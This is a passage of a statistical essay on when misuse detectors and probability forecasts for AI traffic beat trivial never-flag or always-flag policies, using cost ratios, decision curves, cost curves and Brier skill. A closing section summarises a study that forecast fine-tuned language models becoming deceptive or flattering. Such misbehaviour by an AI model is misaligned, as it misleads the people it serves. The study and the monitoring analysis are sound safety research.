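| 1 in 10,000 | 1,050 to 180,000 | 105 to 198,000 | 10.5 to 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 105,000 to 18 million | 10,500 to 19.8 million | 1,050 to 20 million |

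If misuse becomes ten times rarer, both limits rise about tenfold. To keep the lower limit the same, the company would have to cut its false positive rate to a tenth. This change would hardly affect the upper limit, which depends mostly on the misses.

A better hit rate reduces the lower limit only slightly. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would reduce the limit from 105 to 100. Developers who want to show that their detector is better than nothing would therefore gain much more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few harmful exchanges.

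The π in these formulas must be the base rate in real traffic. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, distinguish this rate from the shares of positive cases in the training and test data, which can both be very different from it. They mention a public data set of DNA splice sites in which half the examples are positive, although the ratio in real sequences is more like 1 to 20. If a company took π from a test set that was half harmful, it would calculate a lower limit of 0.01 for the invented detector instead of 105.

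### Precision and the threshold probability

The number of false alarms per hit is (1 − precision)/precision. The lower limit is thus the same as requiring that

precision > 1/(1 + r)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the probability of harm above which a case is worth acting on. If an exchange has a probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and letting it through has an expected cost of pr. Flagging has the lower expected cost when pr is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as p being greater than 1/(1 + r). *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, derives the same threshold from the profit of treating a sick patient and the loss from treating a healthy one.

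The invented detector's precision is 0.94%. At a cost ratio of 100, this is just below the threshold probability of 0.99%, so acting on its flags isn't justified. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 0.10%, and the precision is well above it, so the same flags are worth acting on.

Similarly, the upper limit requires the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful to be below the threshold probability. For the invented detector, that share is 1 in 198,000. A detector beats both trivial policies when its flagged exchanges are risky enough to act on and its unflagged exchanges are safe enough to leave alone. The lower limit is much easier to check, because a company can estimate precision by having people review a sample of flags, while finding misses requires searching the unflagged traffic.

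The reasoning so far treats every miss as equally bad, but harmful requests differ greatly in severity. Suppose that the 95 exchanges the detector catches are each as bad as 10 false alarms, while the 5 it misses are each as bad as 10,000. The average harmful exchange is then as bad as about 510 false alarms, well inside the range where the detector seems worthwhile. Yet the harm it prevents is only as bad as 950 false alarms, and it raises 9,999. When comparing the detector with never flagging, r therefore has to be the average severity, measured in false alarms, of the cases it catches, and when comparing it with always flagging, the average severity of those it misses. This matters if sophisticated attackers are both the most dangerous users and the best at avoiding detection.

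### Relative economic value

Meteorologists reached these results through the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to Ångström in 1922. In this model, someone can pay C for protection against a possible event, such as ice on a road. They pay C whether or not the event occurs, but without protection they lose L if it does. Paying for protection is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L.

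The cost-loss model is the model above in different units. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L and a hit costs C, so the extra cost of a miss is L − C. The cost ratio is therefore r = (L − C)/C, and the threshold probability 1/(1 + r) equals C/L.

A person who knows only the base rate will either always protect, at an average expense of C, or never protect, at πL, whichever is cheaper. Richardson takes this as the reference and defines the relative value of a forecast as

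V = (reference expense − forecast expense) / (reference expense − perfect expense)

This is the general skill score with money as the measure, or as CAWCR puts it, a skill score of expected expense. Its reference is the cheaper of the two trivial policies, so V is positive exactly when r is between the two limits. In terms of r:

- V = H − F(1 − π)/(πr), where never flagging is the cheaper trivial policy
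- V = 1 − F − (1 − H)πr/(1 − π), where always flagging is the cheaper one

While never flagging has the lower cost of the two trivial policies, the detector's value rises with r, because false alarms matter less as misses become more serious. Once always flagging has the lower cost, the value falls with r, because the detector's misses do more harm. The value is highest at r = (1 − π)/π because the two trivial policies have equal costs there, and the base rate alone gives no reason to prefer either. At this point, both formulas reduce to H − F, the Peirce score, and the threshold probability equals the base rate.

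The invented detector's score of 0.94 therefore equals its economic value only for someone who considers one miss as bad as 9,999 false alarms (a cost ratio of 9,999). Its value is 0.85 at a cost ratio of 1,000 and 0.49 at 100,000. It falls to −0.05 at a ratio of 100 and to −99 at a ratio of 1, where it equals the detector's skill score on accuracy.

Richardson shows how much this matters for real forecasts. He examined five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made by the European weather centre ECMWF for the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. He also lists estimates of C/L from studies of actual decisions:

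| Decision | C/L | Equivalent cost ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 | 7–99 |
| Orchard management | 0.02–0.05 | 19–49 |
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | 32 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |

All of these are below 0.2, which shows that real users can easily fall outside the range in which a skillful forecast helps. The events were different, so these figures don't prove that the rain forecasts were worthless to farmers and airlines.

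Richardson names two limits of the cost-loss model. The model assumes that people can express the consequences as numbers, and that they care only about the average expense over the long run. The second assumption is doubtful for a company that fears one disastrous case more than many small ones with the same total cost. Such a company can still use the formulas if it sets r higher than the expected loss alone would justify. Richardson does roughly this when he replaces money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker.

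### Net benefit and decision curves

Medicine has its own version of the calculation. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed it because the usual measures of accuracy for medical prediction models do not address clinical consequences. Its central quantity is the net benefit:

net benefit = πH − (1 − π)F/r

This is the share of all cases that are hits minus the share that are false alarms, with the false alarms converted into hits at a rate of r to one. Peirce had already proposed such a measure, as the average profit per prediction.

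Doctors usually start with the threshold probability and work out r from it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The threshold probability is then 10%, and 9 of the 10 biopsies are unnecessary, so the urologist considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

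For the invented detector at a cost ratio of 100, the net benefit per million exchanges is 95 − 9,999/100, or about −5 hits, so the detector does slightly more harm than good. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the net benefit is 95 − 9,999/1,000, or about 85 hits. Running the detector is then as good as catching 85 harmful exchanges with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots the net benefit against the threshold probability. The plot also has a "treat none" line, which is always at zero, and a "treat all" line, which follows π − (1 − π)/r. These are the never-flag and always-flag policies. Some points on the three lines, in hits per million exchanges, are:

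| Cost ratio | Threshold probability | Treat none | Treat all | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 0 | −9,899 | −5 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0 | −900 | 85 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0 | 90.0 | 94.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0 | 99.0 | 95.0 |

Vickers and colleagues say both lines are needed because either policy may be the realistic alternative to the model. Urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised blood level of prostate-specific antigen, so a model that selects patients for biopsy has to beat "treat all". In their hypothetical study, the model does so unless the threshold probability is below 2% or 3%. A patient who is that worried about cancer should have the biopsy without consulting the model.

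When the normal policy is to treat everyone, they recommend expressing a model's benefit as the number of unnecessary interventions it avoids. At a threshold of 10%, using their model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers. By the same method, at a cost ratio of 100,000, using the invented detector instead of flagging everything is equivalent to sparing about 490,000 legitimate exchanges per million with no additional misses.

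Near a break-even point, small measurement errors can change whether the detector is better than having none. If the false positive rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the detector's net benefit at a cost ratio of 100 would be +5 hits per million instead of −5. Vickers and colleagues argue for choosing the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as someone in a hurry would take the bus route that has been faster on average. They accept that confidence intervals can help in deciding whether to collect more evidence, and a company this close to breaking even might collect more before committing to either policy.

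### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte developed a similar display for machine learning. The horizontal axis of a cost curve combines the base rate and the cost ratio into one number between 0 and 1:

x = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. A detector is plotted as a straight line from F at the left edge to 1 − H at the right edge. Never flagging is the diagonal rising from 0 to 1, and always flagging is the diagonal falling from 1 to 0. The detector is useful where its line is below both diagonals, an interval Drummond and Holte call its operating range.

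The invented detector's line rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Its operating range, where it beats the trivial policies, runs from x = 0.0104 to x = 0.952, which is most of the graph. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a cost ratio of 1 corresponds to x = 0.0001 and a cost ratio of 100 to x = 0.0099, both below that range. When harm is very rare, a company may well be working in the small part of the graph where the detector does worse than a trivial policy.

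Researchers can overlook this if they don't plot the trivial policies. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of an earlier study comparing training methods for classifiers at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On a data set of sonar readings, where 53% of the cases were positive, they trained decision trees after either duplicating examples of one class or discarding examples of the other. The best trees had an operating range of 0.28 to 0.75 with the first method and 0.25 to 0.82 with the second. Cost ratios of 5 and 10 were outside both ranges, so at those ratios the trees from both methods did worse than a rule that ignores the sonar reading, and comparing the methods would only have shown which did less badly.

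Cost curves and decision curves always agree on which policy is best for a given base rate and cost ratio, since both rest on the same expected costs. They differ in what one can read from them:

| | Decision curve | Cost curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Threshold probability | Base rate and cost ratio combined |
| Vertical axis | Net benefit, in hits per case (higher is better) | Share of the worst possible cost (lower is better) |
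| Base rate | Fixed, usually at the value in the test data | Free to vary |
| Size of the benefit | In concrete units | Only relative to the worst case |

A cost curve is more useful when the company is unsure of the base rate, because changing π moves only the position on the horizontal axis, not the line. A decision curve is easier to explain to someone who has to approve a budget. However, on a linear axis from 0 to 100%, the whole range in which the invented detector is worth using would fall in the first 1% of the plot. Richardson used a logarithmic axis to plot the value of forecasts for a rare rainfall event, and a plot for a misuse classifier needs one too.

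Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with Brier curves, a variant with the same horizontal axis. They prove that the same model is always best on both curves at a given threshold probability. But heights at different thresholds are not comparable between the two, because a decision curve holds the cost of a miss constant and varies the cost of a false alarm, while a Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. So if one model is better for some cost ratios and another is better for others, the model with the larger overall advantage can depend on which curve is used. Neither assumption about costs is right in general, so a company that uses one detector for several purposes should work out the costs for each purpose and add them up.

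In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) trace these plots to the meteorologists Thompson and Brier and to later work by Murphy. They describe the machine-learning versions, including cost curves, as rediscoveries.

### Changing the threshold before giving up

A detector that does worse than never flagging may have the wrong threshold. Suppose the invented detector can also run at a stricter setting, where it catches 70 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raises 500 false alarms. At that setting, it costs less than either never flagging or flagging everything if a miss costs between about 7 and 33,000 times as much as a false alarm.

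The looser setting has 25 more hits and 9,499 more false alarms than the stricter one, or 380 extra false alarms for each extra hit, so it is the better choice only if the cost ratio is above 380. For a company with a cost ratio of 100, the looser setting costs 10,499 units, having no detector costs 10,000, and the stricter setting costs 3,500. That company would do better to raise the threshold than to switch the detector off. At least one of the two settings is worth using at any cost ratio from 7 to 198,000.

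Richardson finds the same advantage in weather forecasting. ECMWF's probability forecasts of rain were more valuable to every user than its single yes-or-no forecast, and valuable to a much wider range of users, because each user could choose a threshold to suit their own costs.

This calculation is optimistic if the company chooses the threshold with hindsight. CAWCR distinguishes a forecast's potential value, which assumes the best threshold for each user, from the actual value users get when they apply a threshold chosen from past data to new cases. The actual value may be lower if conditions change or the past sample is too small. With only 100 harmful exchanges in a million, a company has few examples for choosing a threshold. It can set the threshold directly at 1/(1 + r) only if the scores are calibrated probabilities.

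### Running costs and harm that a flag does not prevent

In the model, we assume that the detector costs nothing to run and that every hit prevents all of the harm. Dropping these assumptions makes it harder for a detector to beat having none.

Let k be the running cost per case, in units of one false alarm. It includes computing power and any delay for users, and the company pays it on every exchange, flagged or not. Let a be the averted fraction, the share of the harm in a caught case that the flag actually prevents. It may be well below 1. A blocked user may rephrase the request and succeed, or find the same information elsewhere, and a monitor that reports an agent's action after the event may prevent only the later consequences. The detector's expected cost per case becomes

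π(1 − aH)r + (1 − π)F + k

and it beats never flagging when

r > ((1 − π)F + k) / (πaH)

For the invented detector, the lower limit on the cost ratio changes as follows:

| Running cost per exchange | All harm averted | Half averted | One tenth averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 211 | 1,053 |
| 0.001 false alarms | 116 | 232 | 1,158 |
| 0.01 false alarms | 211 | 421 | 2,105 |

Halving the averted fraction doubles the limit. A running cost of 0.01, where screening 100 exchanges costs as much as one false alarm, also roughly doubles it, because it adds 10,000 units to the existing 9,999. Better accuracy can't remove this running cost, so the lower limit would still be about 105 even if the detector raised no false alarms.

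Vickers and colleagues include both terms in medical decisions. In their example, a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. To estimate the burden of running a test, Vickers and colleagues ask doctors how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. One divided by that number is the "test harm", which is subtracted from the net benefit.

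When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect misuse classifier finds one for every 10,000 it screens. If a company would not pay for that much screening to find one harmful exchange, no classifier is worth running on that traffic, however accurate it is.

The upper limit changes as well. Always flagging needs no detector, so it avoids the running cost, but its flags prevent no more harm per case than the detector's do. If a is the same for both, the detector beats always flagging when

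r < ((1 − π)(1 − F) − k) / (πa(1 − H))

With a running cost, a hit rate above the false positive rate no longer guarantees that the detector pays for anyone. The lower limit is below the upper limit only if

k < (1 − π)(H − F)

When harm is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the Peirce score is roughly the limit on a detector's running cost per case, measured in false alarms. A detector that costs more than this to run isn't worth having at any cost ratio. The invented detector's limit is 0.94, and an automated classifier should easily cost less than that. For the detector that catches 2 harmful exchanges in 100, the limit is 0.01, so screening 100 exchanges would have to cost less than one false alarm.

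## Can probability forecasts with positive Brier skill lead to worse decisions than no forecast?

A company that knows the probability that an exchange is harmful can flag the exchange when that probability is above the company's threshold, 1/(1 + r). Many detectors output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like such a probability, and forecasters usually grade these numbers with the Brier score. A forecast can have a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate and still lead to worse decisions than no forecast, because the Brier score averages over all possible thresholds and a company uses only one.

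### The Brier score and its reference

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it is harmless:

B = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If a share q of some group of exchanges is harmful and the software gives them all the probability p, their average score is

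q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Meteorologists call such a score "proper".

The climatology forecast scores π(1 − π), which the Brier skill score uses as its reference:

Brier skill = 1 − B / (π(1 − π))

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the climatology forecast has a Brier score of about 0.0001. A forecast that scores 0.0004 has four times that error and therefore a skill of −3, even though its score looks excellent on its own.

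Other forecasts that need no skill get different scores. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 at any base rate. A constant forecast of zero, equivalent to never flagging, scores π, which is almost the same as climatology when harm is rare. A lottery that gives 100% to a randomly chosen share π of cases and 0% to the rest scores 2π(1 − π), twice as bad as climatology. Software whose score is 1.5 times that of climatology therefore has a skill of −0.5 against climatology and +0.25 against the lottery.

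Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no proper score that averages a penalty over cases can give all unskilled forecasts the same value. They consider propriety more important than equal scores for unskilled forecasts, and suggest requiring a forecasting system to beat the best possible unskilled forecast. For the Brier score, that is the constant base rate.

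### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score splits into three parts if one groups the cases by their stated probability. Let p be the probability stated for a group and o the share of the group that turns out to be harmful. Then

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (p − o)² over all cases. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good.
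- Resolution is the average of (o − π)². It is high if the forecast separates risky cases from safe ones.
- Uncertainty is π(1 − π), the score of the climatology forecast.

Substituting this into the skill score gives the form that Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, use for extreme weather:

Brier skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A forecast has positive Brier skill if its resolution, the gain from telling cases apart, exceeds its reliability term, the loss from stating the wrong probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others.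 This forecast is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, but it is clearly more useful. Brier skill correctly ranks it higher. Its resolution is 0.0019, its reliability term is 0.0005 and the uncertainty is 0.0099, so its skill is +0.14, compared with zero for the forecast of 1% for everyone.

### An average over every threshold

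The Brier score is also an average of decision costs. Let t be a company's threshold probability, and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The cost ratio is then (1 − t)/t, which is the r that belongs to that threshold. A harmless exchange with a forecast of p is a false alarm for every company whose threshold is below p, and a harmful one is a miss for every company whose threshold is above p. Adding up the costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

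- for a harmless exchange, ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2
- for a harmful exchange, ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2

These are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score is twice the average cost to companies whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, if each acts on the forecast at its own threshold. Flores and colleagues attribute the general result to Schervish, who showed that every proper score is a mixture of such costs. Proper scores differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

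Weighting all thresholds equally is a poor match for rare harm. Half of the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which only suit companies that consider a false alarm worse than a miss. If a miss is 100 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be between 0.01% and 0.99%, a range that gets about 1% of the weight.

The invented detector's calibrated probabilities are 0.94% for flagged exchanges and 1 in 198,000 for the rest, and their Brier skill is only 0.009. Yet a company with a cost ratio of 1,000 would get 85% of the savings a perfect detector could offer. The skill is low because the Brier score averages over thresholds, and nearly all of them are above 0.94%, where no forecast is high enough to justify flagging an exchange.

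Baggio and Muzy find the same divergence in a theoretical model of weather. In the model, a quantity such as wind speed is the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise, and the event occurs when that quantity exceeds a high threshold. For a forecaster who knows the exact probability on each occasion, the Peirce score tends to 1 and the Brier skill tends to 0 as the event gets rarer. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, making the event a thousand times rarer cuts the Brier skill about tenfold, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor. A low Brier skill for a rare event can therefore be the best possible.

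Another proper score, the log score, spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so small probabilities count for much more than they do in the Brier score. Flores and colleagues consider its range too wide to be useful in medicine and propose averaging only over a range the user chooses. Their version fixes the cost ratio and varies the base rate. With a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight would be on base rates below 1 in 1,000. That would suit a company that knows roughly how bad a miss is but not how common misuse is.

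### Positive skill with costlier decisions

Suppose a company's software gives a probability of 0.9 to 100 of its 1,000,000 exchanges, and 60 of these are harmful. The other 999,900 exchanges get a probability of 0.00004, and 40 of them are harmful. The squared errors add up as follows:

| Stated probability | From harmful exchanges | From harmless exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 × 0.1² = 0.6 | 40 × 0.9² = 32.4 | 33.0 |
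| 0.00004 | 40 × 0.99996² = 40.0 | 999,860 × 0.00004² = 0.002 | 40.0 |
| All | 40.6 | 32.4 | 73.0 |

The climatology forecast would have a total of 99.99, so the Brier skill is 1 − 73.0/99.99, or +0.27.

Now suppose that each flag leads to a report to the police, and that the company considers a wrongful report four times as bad as a miss. The cost ratio is 0.25 and the threshold probability is 0.8. Since 0.9 is above the threshold, the company reports all 100 users. If a miss counts as one unit of loss, the 40 wrongful reports add 160 units and the 40 misses add 40, for a total of 200. Without the forecast, the company would report nobody and its misses would add up to 100 units, so acting on the forecast doubles the loss even though the forecast has positive skill.

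The decisions are worse because the software assigns a probability of 90% to a group in which only 60% of exchanges are harmful. Looking at each threshold separately shows how a positive score hides this. If a false alarm counts as a loss of t and a miss as a loss of 1 − t, acting on the forecast instead of never flagging avoids a loss of 60(1 − t) from misses and adds a loss of 40t from false alarms, for a net gain of 60 − 100t. This is positive for thresholds below 60% and negative for thresholds between 60% and 90%. Above 90%, the company flags nothing. The Brier score adds up the results across thresholds and doubles them, which gives 36 in gains and 9 in losses. The skill is the difference divided by about 100.

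The gains of 36 and losses of 9 are the forecast's resolution and reliability, each multiplied by the million cases. But a company's result depends on its own threshold, not on the average. If that threshold is between 60% and 90% (a cost ratio between 0.11 and 0.67), the company loses by using the forecast.

Few companies would consider a false alarm worse than a miss if a flag only led to a second look, but the same failure can also occur when misses are considered worse. Suppose the software also gives a probability of 2% to 10,000 of the harmless exchanges. This adds only 4 to the total squared error, and the skill is still positive, at +0.23. A company that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a flagging threshold of 1%, so it flags those 10,000 exchanges too. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the company loses 10,040 units from false alarms and 3,960 from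 misses, or 14,000 in total. It would lose 9,900 if it never flagged anything.

### Perfect ranking with negative skill

A forecast with negative Brier skill can also rank every harmful exchange above every harmless one. Suppose the software gives every harmless exchange a probability of 0.02 and every harmful one 0.99. The 999,900 harmless exchanges each add 0.0004 to the total squared error, about 400 in all, which makes the Brier skill about −3.

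With any threshold between 2% and 99%, the company would flag exactly the 100 harmful exchanges. With a threshold of 1%, it would flag all 1,000,000. If that threshold came from a cost ratio of 99, the false alarms would produce a loss of 999,900 units, about a hundred times the 9,900 from never flagging.

On a test set that was half harmful, these probabilities would have a Brier skill of 0.999. Baggio and Muzy explain the difference by deriving, in their model, that errors in the stated probabilities of rare events reduce the skill by their mean square divided by the base rate. An error of two percentage points hardly matters when half the cases are harmful, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it lowers the skill by 0.0004/0.0001, or 4.

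A milder form of this problem appears in intensive care. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of in-hospital death based on a standard severity score, using the public part of a large patient database. The score ranked patients by risk more accurately among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for general conclusions about the two groups.

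A company with enough labelled cases can fix this kind of fault without a better model by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of harm observed at that level. In the invented example, 0.02 would become 0 and 0.99 would become 1. The ranking would not change, but the Brier skill would rise from −3 to 1.

### Why calibrated probabilities cannot lose

The company that reported users to the police lost money because it trusted a wrong probability. If the probabilities are calibrated and the company uses its own threshold, this cannot happen.

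If the probabilities are calibrated, a share p of the exchanges assigned probability p is harmful. The average loss per exchange is then 1 − p if a company flags them all and pr if it lets them all through. A company that uses its own threshold incurs the smaller of the two losses.

The always-flag policy pays 1 − p in every group, and the never-flag policy pays pr in every group. The company therefore pays no more than either policy in any group, and so no more in total. Since the average of calibrated probabilities is the base rate,

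average of min(1 − p, pr) ≤ min(1 − π, πr)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of the better trivial policy. The result holds in expectation, so a company could still have an unlucky month. It also depends on the cost model, which assumes that every miss is equally bad and that the detector costs nothing to run.

The two sides are equal if the stated probabilities are all above or all below the threshold, because the company then treats all exchanges alike, as a trivial policy does. The forecast therefore has value only if some probabilities are above the threshold and others below it. But a calibrated forecast has positive Brier skill whenever it gives different probabilities to different cases, even if they are all on the same side of the threshold.

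A forecast with positive skill can have no value. Suppose the developers of the software with the 0.9 forecasts correct it, so that it gives 0.6 for those 100 exchanges. Its Brier skill rises from 0.27 to 0.36. The company with a threshold of 80% now reports nobody and loses 100 units, the same as it would without the forecast. The calibrated version of the invented detector also has no value at a cost ratio of 100, because its flags aren't worth acting on.

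Flores and colleagues note that a forecast can support good decisions at one threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere, so a company doesn't need calibration at every level. For example, the forecast of 0.02 and 0.99 beats both trivial policies at a threshold of 50%, despite its skill of −3.

### What must go wrong for a detector to lose

Under the cost model, a detector can have a higher expected cost than the better trivial policy for only a few reasons. Its probabilities may have been wrong from the start, the company may be using the wrong threshold, the base rate may have changed, or the detector may cost more to run than it saves.

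Miscalibration can result from a simple misunderstanding about what the number means. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five language models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive Brier skill, at 0.057, while the other four ranged from −0.41 to −0.80. Part of this result may be a scoring error. GPT-5.2-XHigh gave a number below 50% only once, yet 65% of its answers were correct. If its numbers had been probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right only about 40% of the time. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". A company that made the same mistake with a misuse classifier would flag the exchanges that the classifier rated most likely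 to be harmless.

Even calibrated probabilities can lead to bad decisions if the threshold is wrong. A threshold of 50% maximises accuracy, but if the company that reports users to the police adopted it, the corrected forecast of 0.6 would lead to the same 100 reports as before, at a cost of 200 instead of 100. At the same threshold, the calibrated invented detector would flag nothing. A company with a cost ratio of 1,000 would then do no worse than without the detector, but it would miss all the savings the detector could have brought.

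A shifted base rate is the likeliest problem for a detector whose developers calibrated it on a test set. If the invented detector's probabilities came from data that was half harmful, they would be far too high in real traffic:

| | Stated probability | Actual share harmful at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged exchanges | 99.0% | 0.94% |
| Other exchanges | 4.8% | 0.0005% |

The Brier skill of these probabilities is 0.89 on the test set and about −120 in real traffic. A company with a cost ratio of 100 and a threshold of 0.99% would flag everything, since even the safest exchanges get a probability of 4.8%. Its total loss would be 999,900 units, compared with 10,000 if it never flagged anything.

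Flores and colleagues describe the standard correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. It converts each stated probability to odds, multiplies them by the real odds of harm, and divides by the odds of harm in the test set. Here, the real odds are 1 to 9,999 and the test odds are 1 to 1, so the stated 99.0%, which corresponds to odds of 95 to 1, becomes odds of about 1 to 105, or 0.94%. The correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless exchanges has changed. It would fail if attackers had also learned to write requests that the detector scores lower than the harmful requests in the test set.

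The proof does not include running costs, which can make a calibrated detector worse than no detector. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the invented detector saves about 85,000 units per million exchanges compared with never flagging. If screening an exchange costs more than 0.085 times as much as a false alarm, the company would do better without the detector. If the detector's stated probabilities never cross a company's threshold, it saves nothing and any running cost is a loss.

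### Two references for forecasts of misalignment

The choice of reference makes a large difference in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether forecasters can predict a language model's misbehaviour from the data set it will be trained on. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 data sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. A case counted as positive if the misbehaviour increased significantly, and by more than it typically did after training on harmless data. The 426 test cases used the five most capable models, with data sets that the forecasters had not been trained on. Of these cases, 95 (22%) were positive.

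The best forecaster combined four signals in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Two were ratings from an AI system that read the data set and judged how coherently and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. The other two were how often that kind of misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The researchers also gave these signals to GPT-5.6 Sol in a prompt, and they trained an open model, Inkling, to make forecasts.

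One of the study's reference points is a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. A constant forecast of 22.3% would score 0.173. The skill of each forecaster against the two constants is:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against 22.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on four signals | 0.134 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Base rate of each kind of misbehaviour | 0.153 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
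| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.165 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.177 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Inkling, untrained | 0.190 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals | 0.206 | 0.18 | −0.19 |

All six have skill against a constant forecast of 50%, but three do worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, 22.3%. Nobody knew that rate in advance, and Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that taking the base rate from the test data makes the skill score improper in small samples. Using the test rate makes little difference here, because about 24.6% of the training cases were positive, and a constant forecast of 24.6% would have scored 0.174.

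GPT-5.6 Sol has the worst Brier score in the table, but it ranked the cases almost as well as the logistic regression did. The chance that a random positive case got a higher forecast than a random negative one was 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.1% for the regression. Its problem was calibration, as in the example with 0.02 and 0.99. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the regression was trained on outcomes that already reflected the numerical cut-off for a positive case, while the prompted models were given the rule only in words.

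The base rate of each kind of misbehaviour is a more demanding reference than either constant. The regression's skill against it is 0.12, or 0.08 using the slightly worse Brier score of 0.140 in another of the paper's tables. Forecasts from these base rates alone can't separate dangerous data sets from safe ones, because every data set gets the same forecast for a given kind of misbehaviour. Their skill comes from pooling kinds of misbehaviour that aren't equally common. Within a single kind, they ranked cases no better than chance, while the regression ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 79% of the time.

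The study also tried to use the forecasts for a decision, namely which examples to remove from a set of ordinary conversations before training. A classifier that saw the forecasts removed 244 of 1,000 examples, and the trivial policy for comparison was to remove 244 at random. The figures are the average increase in how often the model chose the misbehaving answer:

| Model | No removal | Removal guided by forecasts | Random removal |
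|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0205 | 0.0092 | 0.0408 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 0.0130 | 0.0104 | 0.0171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0128 | 0.0117 | 0.0073 |

Guided removal did better than no removal on all three models, but on GPT-4.1 random removal did better than both. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between guided removal and no removal. The effects are small, and choosing individual examples is a different task from forecasting the effect of a whole data set. Even so, forecasts with positive Brier skill did not reliably lead to better decisions than a trivial policy.

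### Comparing Brier scores across base rates

A Brier score of 0.134 is hard to interpret without the base rate. It corresponds to a skill score of 0.46 if half the cases are positive, 0.23 if 22% are, and −1.8 if 5% are. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn against comparing Brier scores across base rates, and they show that the same problem can arise within a single test.

Their example has 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions, and gets an overall Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's overall score is about 0.10, which looks better because lower Brier scores are better.

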